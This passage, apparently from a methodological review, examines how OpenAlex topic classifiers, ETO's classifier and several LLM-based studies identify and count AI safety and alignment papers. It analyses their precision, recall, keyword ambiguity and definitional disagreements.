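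These figures measure precision but not recall, because the experts did not list topics that the classifier had missed. The experts also saw the classifier's suggestions, and may have accepted some that they would not have thought of themselves. Some errors resembled MEDLINE's apple problem. For example, the classifier labelled a proposal as research on diamond because it mentioned a diamond anvil cell, a device for squeezing samples. Tan and colleagues recommend using the classifier to suggest topics that applicants then confirm, but not to label old proposals without human checks.

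### The October 2026 classifier

In October 2026 OpenAlex replaced its classifier but kept its list of topics. To build the new classifier, OpenAlex had Claude Opus 5.5 choose topics for 2 million works, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on those choices. The new classifier reads the title, abstract and source name in any language and does not use citations. OpenAlex published three comparisons of the new classifier with the old one.

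| Papers tested | Reference labels | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random works, topic | Chosen by two AI judges | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| Random works, field | Chosen by two AI judges | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| arXiv papers, field | Category chosen by the authors | 75% | 83% |

The test behind the first two rows favours the new classifier, as OpenAlex itself points out. The judges saw only the title and abstract and picked the topic that fitted best. The new classifier was trained to do the same task using another LLM's answers, whereas the old one was trained to predict a paper's citation cluster. If a paper introduces a statistical test and mostly ecologists cite it, the old classifier could put it in an ecology topic and be right about the cluster, but the judges would choose a statistics topic and count the ecology topic as an error. AI judges may also make some of the same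 mistakes as the new classifier, which would raise its score further.

Tan and colleagues' figure of 56% for the old classifier can't be compared directly with 24.8%, because the tests differ in difficulty. Their experts only had to decide whether a suggested topic was relevant, and several topics could be right at once. The AI judges had to choose one topic from 4,516, and any other topic counted as wrong, even a closely related one.

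The measured improvement also depends on which papers are sampled. A random work in OpenAlex may be a dataset, a record with no abstract or a paper in a language other than English. OpenAlex says the new classifier gains most on such records, because they gave the old one little information. AI papers usually have an informative title and an English abstract, so the nearest match in the table is arXiv papers. On these, the old classifier already found the right field 75% of the time. The new one cuts field errors by about a third, from 25% to 17%, which is a far smaller improvement than the random sample suggests. The papers' authors chose the reference labels, so the labels favor neither classifier.

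Neither test shows how often the classifier gives an AI paper the right topic. The arXiv comparison covers only fields, and nearly all alignment papers belong to the same field, computer science. If the classifier put a paper on value alignment into a topic about image registration, the field would still be correct.

OpenAlex also publishes a score for each topic, the probability that it is the paper's main one. The new classifier is at least 90% sure about 64% of works, and it is right on 94.5% of those. If this comes from the same random test as the overall 81.7%, then accuracy on the other 36% is only about 59%:

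(81.7 − 0.64 × 94.5) / 0.36 ≈ 59

Map-makers can use the scores to decide which papers to read themselves. Dropping every uncertain paper would be riskier, because these are likely to include papers from a new field that fits no topic well. OpenAlex suggests searching all three of a paper's topics to improve recall, but the second and third often score close to zero, so a search without a minimum score will also return weak matches.

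### Studies that used the old topics

The switch changed the topic of at least 56.9% of random works. The new classifier matches the judges on 81.7% of them and the old one on 24.8%, and any work on which only the new one matches must have changed topic. The same reasoning shows that at least 45.6% changed field. The topics kept their names and identifiers, so a query written before October 2026 still runs but returns a different set of papers.

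Nobody can use the current data to reproduce the numbers in published studies that used the old topics, so OpenAlex has released a file of every work's old topics as of 5 October 2026. Its interface will run the old classifier on request until 13 January 2027, and the code and training data remain public. Change files released with the announcement list each topic's works before and after the switch and show which topics the old works moved to. Anyone mapping the literature should check a topic in these files before comparing its old and new counts.

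Research groups that keep their own copy of OpenAlex often update it by downloading only the records marked as changed, but the switch did not mark records as changed. Their copies would keep the old topics on old papers while new papers arrived with new ones, causing a break in every trend line in October 2026. OpenAlex tells these groups to reload everything from the 14 October snapshot.

Whether an old study was wrong depends on its question. The old topics were estimates of which research community a paper belonged to, while the new ones are estimates of what its abstract is about. The new topics are better for mapping subject matter, but the citation clusters themselves, which CWTS publishes, may be better for studying how communities grow and split.

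The switch also changed measures that seem unrelated to topics, such as field-weighted citation impact, which compares a paper's citations with those of other papers in the same subfield. Most papers now have a different score even though their citation counts have not changed.

### Does any topic match alignment?

None of the 4,516 topics is likely to correspond to alignment research. CWTS clustered 71 million publications, so the average topic holds about 15,700. The LessWrong tracker found only 2,328 safety papers at conferences, and 999 of them date from 2026, after CWTS had built the clusters. Alignment papers also tend to build on general work on language models and reinforcement learning, so citation links would have pulled many of them into the clusters for those subjects.

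CWTS has since repeated the exercise. Its *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* (2025) covers 87 million publications from an August 2025 snapshot, so a field that grew quickly had a better chance of forming its own cluster. OpenAlex still uses the original list, so although the new classifier analyzes alignment papers more thoroughly than the old one did, it has the same options to choose from.

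OpenAlex also gives each paper only one primary topic. Its example is a paper on the statistics of cancer trials, which touches several subfields but goes under one. A paper on whether an AI system could have legitimate authority might go under philosophy, and one on preference learning under machine learning, though an alignment researcher would want both on the map.

Map-makers can test this by looking up the topics of 50 well-known alignment papers, in both the frozen file and the current data. If the papers are spread over a dozen topics, a search by topic will miss many similar papers or bring in a lot of unrelated work. If most share one or two topics, the next step is to read a sample of the other papers in those topics, since they may hold far more general machine learning than alignment. Instead of relying on topics, ETO trained its own classifier to label AI safety papers in OpenAlex.

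### Four databases, seventy AI papers

One small study, Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo's *Are Scientific Annotations Consistently Represented across Science Knowledge Graphs?*, did look at AI papers, using labels from before the switch. It compared four scholarly knowledge graphs, which are databases that link papers to subjects, authors and datasets. Two, OpenAlex and the European service OpenAIRE, assign subjects automatically. Volunteers write the labels for the Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG). Papers with Code combined automatic labels with community editing.

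The researchers began with about 200 AI papers from 2023 to 2025 and kept the 70 that all four databases had labelled. One researcher then read each title and abstract and removed labels that were off-topic, too general or too specific. The remaining labels served as the reference.

| Database | Labels per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORKG | 2.8 | 66% | 98% |
| OpenAlex | 12.4 | 39% | 100% |
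| OpenAIRE | 7.4 | 35% | 72% |
| Papers with Code | 16.7 | 27% | 99% |

The recall figures mean little because the reference contained only labels that the databases had supplied. A database could therefore leave out a paper's main subject and still score 100%. The precision figures are more useful, but the researchers counted a label as correct only if its wording matched the reference exactly. For OpenAIRE, the annotator accepted 257 of 520 labels (49%), but the published precision is 35%, most likely because some accepted labels were reworded in the reference and then failed to match. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

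OpenAlex's 39% covers both its topics and its "concepts", an older set of labels that OpenAlex has since stopped maintaining because it matched papers too freely. Some labels were still far from the paper's subject. "Pride and Prejudice", a paper on how language models favour their own output, got labels from law and political science, apparently because of the word "prejudice". OpenAlex labelled a paper on training small language models as meteorology. Papers with Code gave one technical report a label, probably spam, about how to telephone an airline.

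No paper had a label that all four databases shared, even after the annotator had removed the bad labels. The two automatic systems shared 71 labels across the 70 papers, while no other pair shared more than 18. Some of this disagreement comes from vocabulary, because one database may use "computer vision" where another uses the name of a specific task. But maps based on label counts will differ between databases, and would differ even if every label were correct.

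### Bad abstracts

A classifier's accuracy is limited by the information in each paper's record. The new OpenAlex classifier depends on the abstract more than anything else, because it no longer uses references. Abstracts also mattered in Tan and colleagues' tests of the old classifier, which did use references. Removing the abstract changed the suggested topics for 88% of proposals, while removing the references changed them for 62%. Removing the discipline, which stood in for the journal name, changed them for 5%.

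OpenAlex has abstracts for about 87% of papers, compared with more than 92% in Web of Science and Scopus, according to an earlier comparison cited by Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026) in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*. They checked the abstract field for a random sample of 10,000 English-language journal articles that OpenAlex listed as having an abstract, and found that 12% did not have a valid one.

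The most common fault, found in 29% of the invalid records, was text with too little content, such as only the concluding sentence of a longer abstract. Other invalid records contained citation details, part of the introduction, or cookie notices and menus copied from a web page. Many of the truncated abstracts stopped at exactly 200 characters, which suggests a fault in how the database imports text. A classifier given a cookie notice will usually still return a topic, and nothing in the result shows the error.

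The researchers found it hard to agree on what counts as a valid abstract. Two people and two LLMs each rated the first 1,000 records. One person rejected 6.8% and the other 23.1%, with a kappa of 0.38 between them. The two people then discussed every disputed record, wrote rules and put them in a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, which labelled all 10,000 records. Claude matched the agreed labels on 96% of the first 1,000, though the researchers had used those same records to write the rules. Claude rejected 148 of them, including 30 that the people had accepted.

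About 20% of abstracts were invalid for papers from before 2000, compared with 6.5% for papers from 2020 to 2025, the more relevant figure for alignment. However, the sample left out preprints and uncited papers, which are common in a young field, and the researchers expect a higher rate of invalid abstracts among them.

The source name is another input that can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAlex corrected the source of 44 million works, and *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (2026) reports that 20.6 million of them had no source before the fix. The effect on topics was probably small, since the journal name mattered little in Tan and colleagues' tests.

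### Missing topics and wrong document types

For several months in 2025 and 2026, many papers in OpenAlex had no topic. In November 2025 OpenAlex moved to a rewritten system, which added 190 million works, according to Priem (2025) in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*. In February 2026 Augustyn (2026) reported on a user forum, in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, that about 27% of documents had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Another user replied that the problem began with papers from October 2025 and that more than 80% had no topic in November. OpenAlex added topics to 35 million works on 3 March 2026.

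Any topic count that includes those months appears to show research collapsing in late 2025. If a subject produced 100 papers each month and 80% of November's had no topic, the chart would show 20 for November. A fast-growing subject would seem to have stopped growing. Because the fault affected nearly every subject, someone mapping the literature could have spotted it by plotting all subjects together. Comparing each subject's share of the labelled papers would have removed most of the effect if the missing topics were spread evenly.

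About 10% of works still have no topic, mostly because they have too little text to classify. The classifier also gives topics to datasets and catalogue entries, and OpenAlex warns that records of fusion reactor experiments make up much of the count for a few topics. People mapping a literature therefore usually count only certain document types, but the type recorded for a work can also be wrong.

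Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, in *Investigating Document Type Discrepancies Between OpenAlex and the Web of Science*, matched 6.6 million records from 2021 to 2023 that appeared in both databases. OpenAlex labeled about 302,000 of them as articles or reviews when Web of Science did not. After checking a sample, the researchers estimated that OpenAlex was wrong in 87% of these cases, or about 4% of all matched records. Most were editorials, book reviews and letters. Web of Science made the reverse mistake about 5,400 times.

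OpenAlex replaced its system for classifying document types in July 2026. Rohan Mantena, an engineer on the project, describes the new system as an ordered list of about 160 rules that look for clues such as a title beginning with "Erratum to". Its first run changed the type of 49.6 million works, about a tenth of the catalogue. Three LLMs from different model families labelled 1,000 works without seeing the old or new types. The old types matched the LLMs' majority label 69.3% of the time and the new ones 78.1%. The system calls a work an article when no rule applies, so some editorials and letters are still mislabelled as articles.

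This correction can remove alignment papers from a map. OpenAlex used to class conference papers as articles, and the overhaul raised the number of works labelled as conference papers from 2.8 million to 18.2 million. A NeurIPS paper that appeared in an articles-only search in June 2026 may no longer appear. OpenAlex's advice for counting works by topic includes a sample filter that keeps only articles, reviews, books and book chapters. That filter would leave conference papers and preprints off a map of alignment research, and these probably make up most of the field's formal publications.

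## Deciding which papers count as alignment or AI safety research

Neither arXiv nor OpenAlex has a subject label for alignment, so anyone who wants to count alignment papers has to decide paper by paper what to include. An early attempt, CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), defined AI safety as "research to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems", but used citation clusters to map only robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

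Four later projects have tried to automatically identify all the papers that belong to the field. ETO trained a classifier for its Research Almanac, a website of statistics on AI research. The LessWrong tracker *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an LLM to label every paper at three conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, searched twelve conferences by keyword and gave the matches to an LLM. Silva and Oduro used one LLM to screen ten conferences and another version of it to examine the candidates.

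| Map | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Method | Safety papers found | Published checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles from any venue | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier trained on rule-made labels | About 45,000 (2018–2023) | Precision 73.1%, recall 79.8%, F1 76.3% on hand-labelled articles |
| LessWrong tracker | 55,794 papers, 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier AI and misalignment | LLM reads title and abstract | 2,328 | None for the safety label |
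| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers, 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad, including robustness and interpretability | Keywords, then LLM | 2,874, plus 609 mixing safety and ethics | Keyword test on 225 papers; 120 LLM decisions reread |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers, 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe | LLM screen, then a second LLM pass | 2,182 | Second model; one author reviewed 131 disagreements |

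The totals are not comparable. ETO defines safety research much more broadly than Silva and Oduro, yet it counts only about 2% of AI articles as safety research, while they count 3.1% of their papers. The difference in years probably explains this. ETO's count stops in 2023, before safety papers became common at conferences, and Silva and Oduro's share for 2020 to 2023 is only 0.9%. ETO also divides by the whole English-language AI literature, which includes many papers that merely apply AI to another subject.

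### What keyword search does with "alignment" and "safe"

Keyword search returns many irrelevant papers. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska searched 37,260 abstracts for seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. After checking a sample of 100 papers, they required at least two matches. They dropped "norm" because it returned too many irrelevant papers. The search still produced 1,089 papers, of which they eventually kept 497 (46%) as having an alignment focus.

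Most of the seven words also have common technical meanings outside AI safety, so requiring two of them still lets in some unrelated papers. For example, a paper about aligning sentences in two languages matches twice if it also mentions the "value" of a parameter.

"Safe" is ambiguous in a less obvious way. Silva and Oduro found that many papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety category used safety vocabulary in another sense, citing conservative reinforcement learning as the example. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. A conservative method keeps the program close to behaviour whose results are already known, so that it does not act on over-optimistic guesses. Researchers may call the resulting behaviour safe when they mean only that it is unlikely to score worse than the old behaviour.

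Leaving ambiguous words out of a keyword search lowers recall. Roytburg and Miller's list of safety keywords includes "AI alignment research" and "value misalignment" but not "alignment" alone. This excludes papers on image registration, but it also misses a paper whose abstract describes a method only as aligning language models with users' wishes, unless another listed phrase appears. The list omits "scheming", although they name scheming in their abstract as a central concern of safety research. It has "jailbreaking" but not "jailbreak", so a search for the exact word would miss many papers on getting past a model's safeguards. CSET warns that keyword queries take a lot of time to build and maintain and risk "going stale". They are poorly suited to alignment research because its vocabulary changes so quickly.

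Ambiguous words can mislead an LLM too. In Silva and Oduro's study, one author reread papers on which two models disagreed and found that the screen had wrongly kept some about bias in the statistical rather than the social sense.

### ETO's trained classifier

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. As a rule of thumb, it includes work on robustness, explainability, reward specification, alignment with human values, undesired bias, and the monitoring and testing of deployed systems. Under this definition, a paper on making an image classifier robust to noisy photographs counts as safety research, as does one on deceptive language models.

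ETO calls the definition "broad by design", but it normally leaves out some work that matters for alignment, including research agendas and arguments about what ethics or fairness should mean. For example, it would probably include a method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values, but not an article arguing that AI developers should favour utilitarian ethics because they are better than duty-based ethics. Papers are also less likely to qualify if their main contribution is to reframe a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the agenda that Roytburg and Miller credit with giving the field its technical form, would probably fall outside ETO's count, and so might much theoretical alignment work.

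To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the first label on 75%. ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 labelling rules, 69 based on keywords, text patterns or publication dates and 14 based on clusters of similar texts. On average, 5.3 rules applied to each article used to develop them, and the rules contradicted one another on 10.5% of articles. ETO combined the rules' outputs into approximate labels and used these to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

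On hand-labelled articles held back for testing, the model had 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall, for an F1 of 76.3%. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for the safety articles and one for the rest, so the F1 for the rest must be about 88.7%. Together, these figures determine what the test articles were like. Per 1,000 articles, the results were approximately:

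| | Safety | Not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 247 | 91 |
| Not flagged | 62 | 600 |

About 31% of the test articles were therefore safety research, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share across the whole AI literature, because at a rate of 13%, ETO would have classed more than a tenth of all AI articles as safety research, and it classed about 2%.

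The likely explanation is that ETO chose some articles to label because they looked related to safety, for example those from relevant workshops. Such a sample contains many near misses, which are harder to reject than typical AI papers, so precision could be higher on the full literature. But safety papers are much rarer there, which lowers precision, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. If the classifier flags 2% of AI articles and wrongly flags 0.5% of those that are not about safety, its precision is about 75%. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, precision is only about 50%. ETO's documentation doesn't report how often the classifier flags articles that are not about safety, so its 73.1% is not an estimate of the share of the 45,000 articles that are about safety.

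The test was also small. If ETO's 15% validation share applied evenly to the hand-labelled articles, the test included about 420 articles, about 130 of them on safety. Precision and recall could each be off by about seven percentage points from chance alone.

A better classifier might not score much higher. ETO's model matched the hand labels on about 85% of articles, compared with 75% for a second human coder (see the table above). If coders agree this often and err independently, no classifier can be expected to match their labels on more than about 85% of articles. ETO's model may have learned its coders' habits, or the articles chosen for double labelling may have been unusually hard. In either case, the labels are now the obstacle to measuring an improvement.

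CSET reports similar F1 scores for some of its other subjects, with 77% for cybersecurity and 79% for chip design and fabrication, but a much higher 93% for the development of large language models. For chips and language models, CSET wrote prompts for an LLM and tested it on a random sample of papers, so the precision figures for those subjects should be more accurate for the full collection than the figure for AI safety.

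ETO also requires that a separate classifier, trained on arXiv's subject tags, label an article as AI before it can count as safety research. The safety classifier's recall does not account for safety papers missed at that step.

### The conference tracker

The LessWrong tracker uses a much simpler method. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses a paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety (described as "frontier & misalignment"), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then scores each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to the paper.

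The post gives no measured error rate for the safety label. It describes the boundary with neighbouring classes as "inherently fuzzy", and the team revised the prompt until the classification seemed fair by their criteria. For a different step, linking papers to safety organisations, they estimate that they missed around 10% of the links. They also considered scoring papers by relevance to existential risk, but found that LLMs judged this poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted one another.

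The makers have published their prompts, their data and the model's reasoning for each paper, so other people could measure the error rate. The searchable list covers only the 2,328 safety papers, which makes a wrongly included paper much easier to notice than a missing one. To estimate recall, someone would have to read a sample of the other 53,466 papers.

The tracker's yearly shares are close to Silva and Oduro's:

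| Year | LessWrong tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

This support is weaker than it looks because both projects used DeepSeek models, gave them nearly the same four classes and showed them only titles and abstracts, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. Two maps can also have the same total but include different papers. Silva and Oduro's figures cover seven more conferences than the tracker's, and a paper-by-paper comparison at the three conferences they share would be a better test.

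Smaller projects have published lists with even less checking. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another LessWrong post, started from about 350 safety papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's model, then kept the papers it was confident were about safety, about 3,000 in all. Choosing only confident cases favours precision, whereas Silva and Oduro's screen favours recall, so the two would give different totals even with the same definition and model. The author acknowledges a bias towards the starting papers and towards arXiv, and reports no error rate. Readers soon found missing papers, including everything from Distill, an online journal known for its interpretability articles. The maker of *The Guardrail*, a website that selects safety papers from arXiv, also acknowledges false positives and false negatives but gives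 no rate.

### Keywords followed by a language model

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one safety or ethics keyword. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each remaining paper's main contribution was in either field, which left 6,442. They tested both steps, but the tests are less reassuring than they first appear.

Roytburg and Miller checked their keywords against 225 papers they had labelled by hand, 75 each on safety, ethics and unrelated subjects. The safety keywords caught 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.67%). However, those papers came from the same surveys used to compile the keywords. This made them especially likely to contain the listed terms, so the figure probably overstates recall across the field.

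The test also found a false-positive rate of 41.3%. Roytburg and Miller took the unrelated papers at random from NeurIPS, so a search with that error rate should have kept at least 40% of the conference, but the real search kept 12.8%. The test may have counted ethics papers as negatives for the safety keywords, which would raise the false-positive rate because the two fields share vocabulary. Or the search they ran may have been stricter than the one they tested. The keyword list also suggests a stricter search, because it contains "testing" and "validation", which appear in so many machine learning abstracts that a search using them would probably have kept more of the conference. A stricter search would have missed more safety papers than the test indicates.

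The counts for individual conferences point to a further problem.

| Conference | Papers collected | Matched a keyword | Kept by the LLM | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 (12.8%) | 1,038 | 53% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 (5.8%) | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 (5.6%) | 406 | 90% |
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 (11.7%) | 2,156 | 35% |

NeurIPS papers matched the keywords more than twice as often as ICLR and ICML papers, and the LLM rejected almost half of the NeurIPS matches but almost none from ICLR. The three conferences publish much the same kind of research, so both rates should be similar across them. The ICML and NeurIPS data lack 2025, but that seems unlikely to produce such a large difference. The search probably did not run in the same way on every conference. If so, the smaller numbers at ICLR and ICML partly reflect missed papers.

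Two annotators reviewed 120 of the LLM's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, with 111 examples. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the number is almost certainly raw agreement, not corrected for chance. The annotators agreed with the LLM on 109 and 113 decisions, or 91% and 94%. This is good evidence that the LLM followed the prompt, but the check didn't cover papers with no matching keyword, because the LLM never saw them.

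Roytburg and Miller's network analysis, the main subject of their study, also does not use the LLM's decision to separate safety from ethics. It divides each paper's number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with only safety keywords is "pure" safety, and one ethics keyword makes it mixed. A safety paper that mentions "transparency" in passing would therefore count as a bridge between the fields.

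### A screen, a second pass and a second model

Silva and Oduro define AI safety as work that aligns, interprets or secures highly capable AI to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They acknowledge that this is narrower than some definitions, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. They chose it because it determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety frameworks, and they wanted to study what it leaves out.

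Silva and Oduro's first pass put each of the 69,290 papers into one of four classes and kept 8,374, of which 3,172 were in the safety class. In the second pass, another version of the model got a longer prompt with worked examples of difficult cases. It rated how central safety was to each paper, from a side note to the primary goal, and they dropped the papers in which it was a side note. The model could flag a safety paper as belonging under ethics, for example, but the second pass could not change a paper's class.

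Silva and Oduro then ran Gemma 4, a Google open-weight model, with the same prompts on samples of the papers. With the samples weighted to match the full collection, the models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers in the first pass. In the second pass, they agreed on whether safety was more than a side note for 85% of papers. Kappa for this label is only 0.46, partly because most papers pass that test. Silva and Oduro call it their weakest label, and it reduces 3,172 safety candidates to 2,182.

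One author reread all 131 disagreements between the main model and Gemma on the labels that mattered to the findings. On 30 disagreements about keeping or dropping a paper, the author sided with the main model 12 times and with Gemma 18 times. In all 18 cases, the main model had kept a paper it should have dropped, which is the kind of error expected from a screen tuned for recall. On the 34 disagreements about whether safety was more than a side note, the author sided with the main model 29 times. This shows that the main model interprets the written rule as its authors do more often than Gemma does, though a reader with a different idea of "side note" might have sided with Gemma more often.

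The review found no paper that the screen had wrongly dropped. But it covered only 100 papers from each of the two discarded classes, too few to rule out a miss rate of about 3% even if Gemma caught every mistake. Since the screen dropped 60,916 papers, it could have lost as many as 1,800 on safety and ethics combined, though the true number may be far smaller. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their review does not cover papers on which both models made the same mistake.

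### The same topics on three maps

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. The results are easier to understand after seeing where each written definition puts some common topics. ETO has only one category, so a paper is either in or out.

| Topic | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of an image classifier | In | Safety | Reliability |
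| Attacks that make a chatbot misbehave | In | Safety | Safety |
| How a model represents information internally | In | Safety | Safety |
| Social bias in a language model | In | Ethics | Ethics, with exceptions |
| Privacy-preserving training | Usually out | Ethics | Ethics |

The definitions agree on language-model attacks but disagree on robustness, which for years was a large part of what researchers called AI safety. Explainability is harder to place. Silva and Oduro classify work that gives general insight into how models reason as safety, explanations for people affected by a decision as ethics, and methods for explaining a particular narrow model's output as reliability.

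### The 4,317 matched papers

Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, conference and year. They found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept from the conferences both studies cover. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first pass classified those papers.

| Label in the earlier study | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
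| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Silva and Oduro's first pass kept the ethics label on 81.1% of the papers that the earlier study called ethics, but kept the safety label on only 27.3% of its safety papers (about 514 of 1,882). Because that pass was generous, the share they finally counted as safety is probably lower. It would be about 19% if their second pass kept these papers at its usual rate.

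Of the 1,368 safety papers that lost the label, about 583 moved to reliability, and nearly all of these moves must come from a difference in definitions. Roytburg and Miller's prompt defines safety as making systems that are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", while Silva and Oduro created a separate class to keep general reliability work out of safety. A reader who prefers the broad definition can add the two classes together, in which case 58.3% of the earlier safety papers still count.

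About 181 papers were classified as ethics. Differences in definition probably explain most of these too. The earlier study's prompt uses preventing a language model from producing harmful content as an example of safety. If the harmful content is racist stereotypes, Silva and Oduro's rules would usually classify the paper as ethics.

The other 604 papers went to general machine learning. The reliability class can't explain these, because a paper on robustness would have gone into that class. Silva and Oduro attribute the change to the papers using safety vocabulary in another sense. If that is right, the earlier map misclassified them even under its own broad definition, and about a third of the papers it labeled as safety research were errors.

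That estimate is probably too high. Roytburg and Miller's annotators reread 120 of the LLM's decisions. Judging by the LLM's acceptance rates for the conferences they sampled, about 30 of these should have been papers accepted as safety. If a third of those were wrong, each annotator should have rejected about ten. But one annotator disagreed with the LLM on 11 decisions of any kind, and the other on seven. Nearly all their disagreements may have been about wrongly accepted safety papers, but it seems more likely that they considered many papers of this type to be safety research.

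Safe exploration, which means getting a learning system to avoid harmful actions while it tries things out, is one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda that Roytburg and Miller use to describe the field. A paper on reinforcement learning under safety constraints could therefore reasonably count under their definition but not under Silva and Oduro's, which is about highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro's screen may also have dropped some papers by mistake. So just over half of the papers that changed label did so for mainly definitional reasons, and the remaining 44% are a mixture of definitional differences and possible errors that we cannot separate using the table.

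Reading a sample of the papers would separate disagreement about meaning from error with fairly little effort. Someone could judge a random 100 of the 604 papers against Roytburg and Miller's written definition, which would estimate the share of errors to within about ten percentage points. A fuller experiment would run each study's procedure with the other's definition on the same papers. It would show whether the labels changed mostly with the definition, which would indicate a disagreement about meaning, or mostly with the procedure, which would indicate error.

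Agreement between the two maps also varies by venue. Silva and Oduro put 96.6% of the earlier study's FAccT papers in either ethics or safety, compared with 37.3% of its NeurIPS papers. FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where nearly every paper is about ethics in some sense, so two classifiers have little room to disagree. Such venues partly explain the high agreement on ethics papers. The two maps differ most at general conferences, where the boundary is difficult to draw.

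### Papers that the broader map lacks

The cross-tabulation starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it can show how many of them Silva and Oduro reject, but not how many of Silva and Oduro's safety papers the earlier study missed. The second number would also be useful, because different definitions of safety can't easily explain those missed papers. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition should fit almost entirely inside Roytburg and Miller's broader one.

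The safety column adds up to about 678 papers, while Silva and Oduro's first pass found 3,172. Part of the difference comes from coverage rather than error. Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS or ICML, and they downloaded their language-processing papers in October 2025, before that year's EMNLP conference. At the rate Silva and Oduro's screen flagged papers in 2025, those three conferences would account for about 850 of its safety candidates, leaving about 2,300 that Roytburg and Miller could have found.

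Some of Roytburg and Miller's papers also failed to match by title. If the usual proportion of these are safety papers, the number found rises from 678 to about 855, or 37% of 2,300. Silva and Oduro's second pass later rejected 31% of safety candidates. Even if Roytburg and Miller had none of the rejected papers, they would have found only a little over half of the rest.

This is a rough calculation, and a few of the papers are missing by design, since Roytburg and Miller told the LLM to reject datasets and surveys without a new contribution to the field. The result is still far from the 90.67% in their keyword test. The most likely cause of the gap is the keyword step, which discarded 88% of the collection before the LLM classified anything. These omissions are probably the largest error on the earlier map, and the cross-tabulation doesn't include them.

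The missing papers could also affect Roytburg and Miller's main finding, that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together. A safety paper that uses few of the standard phrases seems more likely to come from outside the core safety community. If the missing papers are of this kind, the field may be less closed than it appears in the network. If they are ordinary jailbreak papers, the effect could be small.

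### A wrong label and a disputed definition

A label is wrong if someone who accepts the map's definition would change the label after reading the paper carefully. Silva and Oduro's screen made this kind of error when it kept a paper on statistical bias as AI ethics research.

In disputed cases, people agree about what a paper contains but disagree about whether such work belongs in the field. For example, a curator of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a hand-compiled list, called the papers of Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, "very borderline" for inclusion. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society.) On reflection, the curator said, they would leave out the paper under discussion. The curator thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. Yet according to Silva and Oduro,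 the definition of safety in Roytburg and Miller's map of the literature follows an agenda that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote.

Coders' mistakes are harder to distinguish from differences in interpretation when the written definition is vague. ETO's coders used the same definition and still disagreed on a quarter of the articles. Some of those disagreements must have been mistakes that rereading would fix. Others probably came from phrases such as "focused on", because two careful people can disagree about whether safety is a paper's focus or just its motivation. Silva and Oduro's two models also had the most trouble with this question. ETO does not report what happened when coders discussed their disagreements, so the share of each kind is unknown. A map-maker can find out by asking coders to reread disputed papers together and record whether one of them had misread the paper or the rule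 could be read two ways.

The two problems also need different solutions. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels for all four classes, so a reader who thinks robustness is part of AI safety can add the reliability class to the total. Regrouping doesn't help with papers that a keyword search missed or the model misclassified. The only way to find those is to read papers, including a sample of the ones the map left out.

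## Sorting alignment papers into subfields with clusters and topic models

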